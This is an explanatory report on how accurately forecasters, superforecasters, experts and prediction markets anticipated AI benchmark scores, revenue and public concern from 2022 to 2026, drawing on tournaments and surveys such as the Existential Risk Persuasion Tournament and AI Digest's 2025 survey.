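In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), Steinhardt ranks Metaculus level with or slightly ahead of himself. He places the experts from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament third, its superforecasters (people with an outstanding forecasting record across many subjects) fourth, and Hypermind last. The ranking is based on two benchmarks, and Steinhardt was judging his own forecasts alongside the others.

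His placing of the tournament's forecasters was also provisional, because they had forecast scores for 2024 and 2030 but not 2023. In place of the 2024 result, he used Metaculus's August 2023 forecast, which implied a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For a well-calibrated forecast, that chance should be about 5%.

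One person who took part in both Hypermind's contest and the tournament had learned GPT-4's MMLU score many months before the public, and did not answer the MMLU question. The other forecasters were partly guessing a result that a developer already had.

### How the tournament's forecasts turned out

From June to October 2022, the tournament's 169 participants made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, and tried to persuade each other where they disagreed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the organisers later scored the forecasts on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

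The institute's summary of that report, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
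| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts' MMLU forecast was too low but not badly wrong, since an outcome with a 25% probability should happen one time in four. The superforecasters were further off on all four outcomes. The same general improvement in language models raised all of the scores, so the four surprises are not independent.

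Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both groups were too optimistic about some technologies. The superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. A general tendency to expect slow technical progress therefore can't explain why they underestimated AI.

Their low forecasts of spending may be one cause. As Ajeya Cotra points out, both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost $100 million to $180 million. Some participants argued that costs had been steady at around $10 million and that companies were cutting back. But the computing power used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. At that rate, even if the price of computing power halved every year, the cost of a training run would rise from $10 million to $180 million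 in just over three years.

### Extending the trend

A simpler way to forecast is to draw a line through past results and extend it. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the tournament's individual forecasters did not beat this method, and found no evidence that the median of all their forecasts did either. The comparison covers every subject in the tournament, including many quantities that change slowly, so it doesn't show that extending a line works well for AI in particular.

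MMLU shows the strength and the weakness of the method. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in July 2020, and Chinchilla scored 67.5% twenty months later. The table extends a line through those two scores, first in percentage points and then in chance-corrected odds.

| | June 2023 | June 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line in percentage points | 85% | 99% | 114% |
| Line in odds | 84% | 92% | 96% |
| Actual score of a leading OpenAI model | 86.4% (GPT-4) | 88.7% (GPT-4o) | about 93% (o3) |

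The line in percentage points was only about a point too low for 2023, closer than any of the median human forecasts. For 2025 it predicted a score above 100%, because a straight line doesn't account for the ceiling or for the last questions usually being the hardest. The line in odds can't pass 100%, but it was still 3 points too high for 2024 and 2025, partly because some of MMLU's official answers are wrong.

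Scores near zero are just as hard to extrapolate from. Before Minerva, MATH scores were too low to show a trend. After it, a forecast that continued the average pace since early 2021 would have been 85% for June 2023, over 15 points too high. Steinhardt assumed progress would slow to 60% of that pace and forecast 71%, close to the actual 69.6%.

Ho and colleagues forecast progress by extending the trend on their combined capability scale, which avoids the floor and ceiling of any single benchmark. To test the method, they used only the record-setting models available at the start of September 2024 and projected the trend over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a record in the test period was a reasoning model, so the trend changed just after the forecast began. The researchers had chosen the September start date to make the test as hard as possible.

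The small error is encouraging, but this was not a real forecast, because the researchers knew the later results when they designed the scale. They have since made a forecast that nobody can check yet, which is that if the trend continues, capability should rise by about three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 by October 2028. They warn that slower growth in computing power could slow progress and that AI systems helping with AI research could speed it up.

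Metaculus users predicted MMLU progress well over a similar period. In July 2022, their median forecasts for the best score were 88% for June 2024 and 93% for June 2025, almost exactly what GPT-4o and o3 later scored.

### Did forecasters underestimate everything about AI?

A separate Metaculus tournament suggests that forecasters did not foresee the pace. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned it in 2019, and 69 of its 111 questions had clear answers by June 2023. Prieto (2023) checked where each result fell in Metaculus's combined forecast in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*. If the forecasts were unbiased, the results should be spread evenly across the percentiles.

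Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as technology companies' market value, though that could have been chance. Across all the forecasts, these errors cancelled out.

Prieto doubts that all of these quantities are good measures of progress in AI. One set of questions concerned the world's largest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. Another concerned the number of papers in a six-month period, which depends on conference deadlines. The forecasts were also not very good. About 70% of them did better than spreading the probability evenly over all possible answers, but their average score was well below Metaculus's usual standard, despite prize money.

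### The 2025 survey

In late 2024, the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress up to the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the 421 responses with AI Digest. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the performance of the starting code and a score of 1 matches that of human experts.

| Benchmark | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result | 80% ranges that contained the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
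| RE-Bench (machine-learning engineering) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |

The forecasters underestimated Cybench by 20 points and OSWorld by 13, overestimated SWE-bench Verified by 7, and were almost exactly right about the other two. The last column covers the forecasters who chose to give a range. About 80% of their ranges should have contained the result, and by that standard they were somewhat overconfident about Cybench and reasonably well calibrated on the rest.

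Some forecasters expected developers to avoid publishing high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at cyberattacks draws scrutiny. Others judged the tasks hard without looking at the existing trend. On SWE-bench Verified, many expected scores to climb quickly to the ceiling of around 90%, as scores often do once models start making progress on a benchmark.

The FrontierMath forecast was excellent partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 24%, up from a previous record of 2%. *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* reports that people who answered before the announcement gave a median forecast for the end of 2025 that was below o3's score. Their median was about 30 points too low, and the median of those who answered afterwards was about 10 points too high. The combined forecast of 40% was close to the result because these errors nearly cancelled.

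By May, AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* reported that o4-mini, given 32 hours in total, had already passed the median human expert on five of RE-Bench's seven tasks taken together. The final score of 1.13 also covers only five tasks, and METR had not tested some of the strongest models of late 2025.

AI Digest recruited most of these forecasters through its newsletter and the social network X, and they were not representative of AI researchers or the public. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of the respondents expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

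People with such views might tend to predict faster progress, so their accuracy doesn't show that forecasters in general improved between 2021 and 2025. Within the survey, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 did forecast higher benchmark scores than the others. But they were no more accurate, and the small difference between the two groups could easily have been due to chance.

### Early results from 2026

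Some forecasts for the end of 2026 already look too low. *Hurtling through 2026* predicted in mid-January that the 50% time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, the forecaster considered that clearly too conservative. Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and at a doubling every four months the horizon would pass 24 hours by the summer. METR may struggle to confirm that, because the tasks behind its original measurements last at most 16 hours.

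The author also predicted that AI systems would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. It was unclear whether this prediction had failed, though it first seemed to have after a run of new AI proofs. Benchmark forecasts are rarely this ambiguous, because a score can be compared directly with the predicted number.

The January forecast was that the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index would reach 169 by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September, and at the recent pace of 14 points a year, the record would reach about 170 by the end of December. So far, the forecast of a steady trend in the index looks more accurate than the time horizon forecast.

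### Predicting the effects

Predicting a model's benchmark score is easier than predicting what the model will be able to do in practice. Ajeya Cotra describes two surveys in which AI Impacts, a research group, asked machine-learning experts when AI would reach various practical milestones. In 2016, the experts expected software to write simple sorting programs in about 2026, but it could do so by 2021. In mid-2022, experts thought a model that could write a high-school history essay was still years away, but ChatGPT, released a few months later, could write one. Robotics and game-playing, however, advanced more slowly than the experts had expected in 2016.

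In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in late 2025 was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. An out-of-date starting figure explains only part of the error. The more optimistic respondents expected revenue to triple, which would have given only $19 billion even from the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion. Only 58% of respondents' 80% ranges contained the result, the lowest share Epoch AI reports for any question.

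Public concern rose much less than forecasters expected. About 0.6% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, compared with a median forecast of 2%. The forecasters also expected too little commercial success, but they got most of the benchmark scores roughly right.

The respondents also correctly expected models to pass RE-Bench's human baseline in 2025. But that forecast was a poor guide to how well models would do research, because RE-Bench's tasks, unlike most research, have clear goals and quick feedback.
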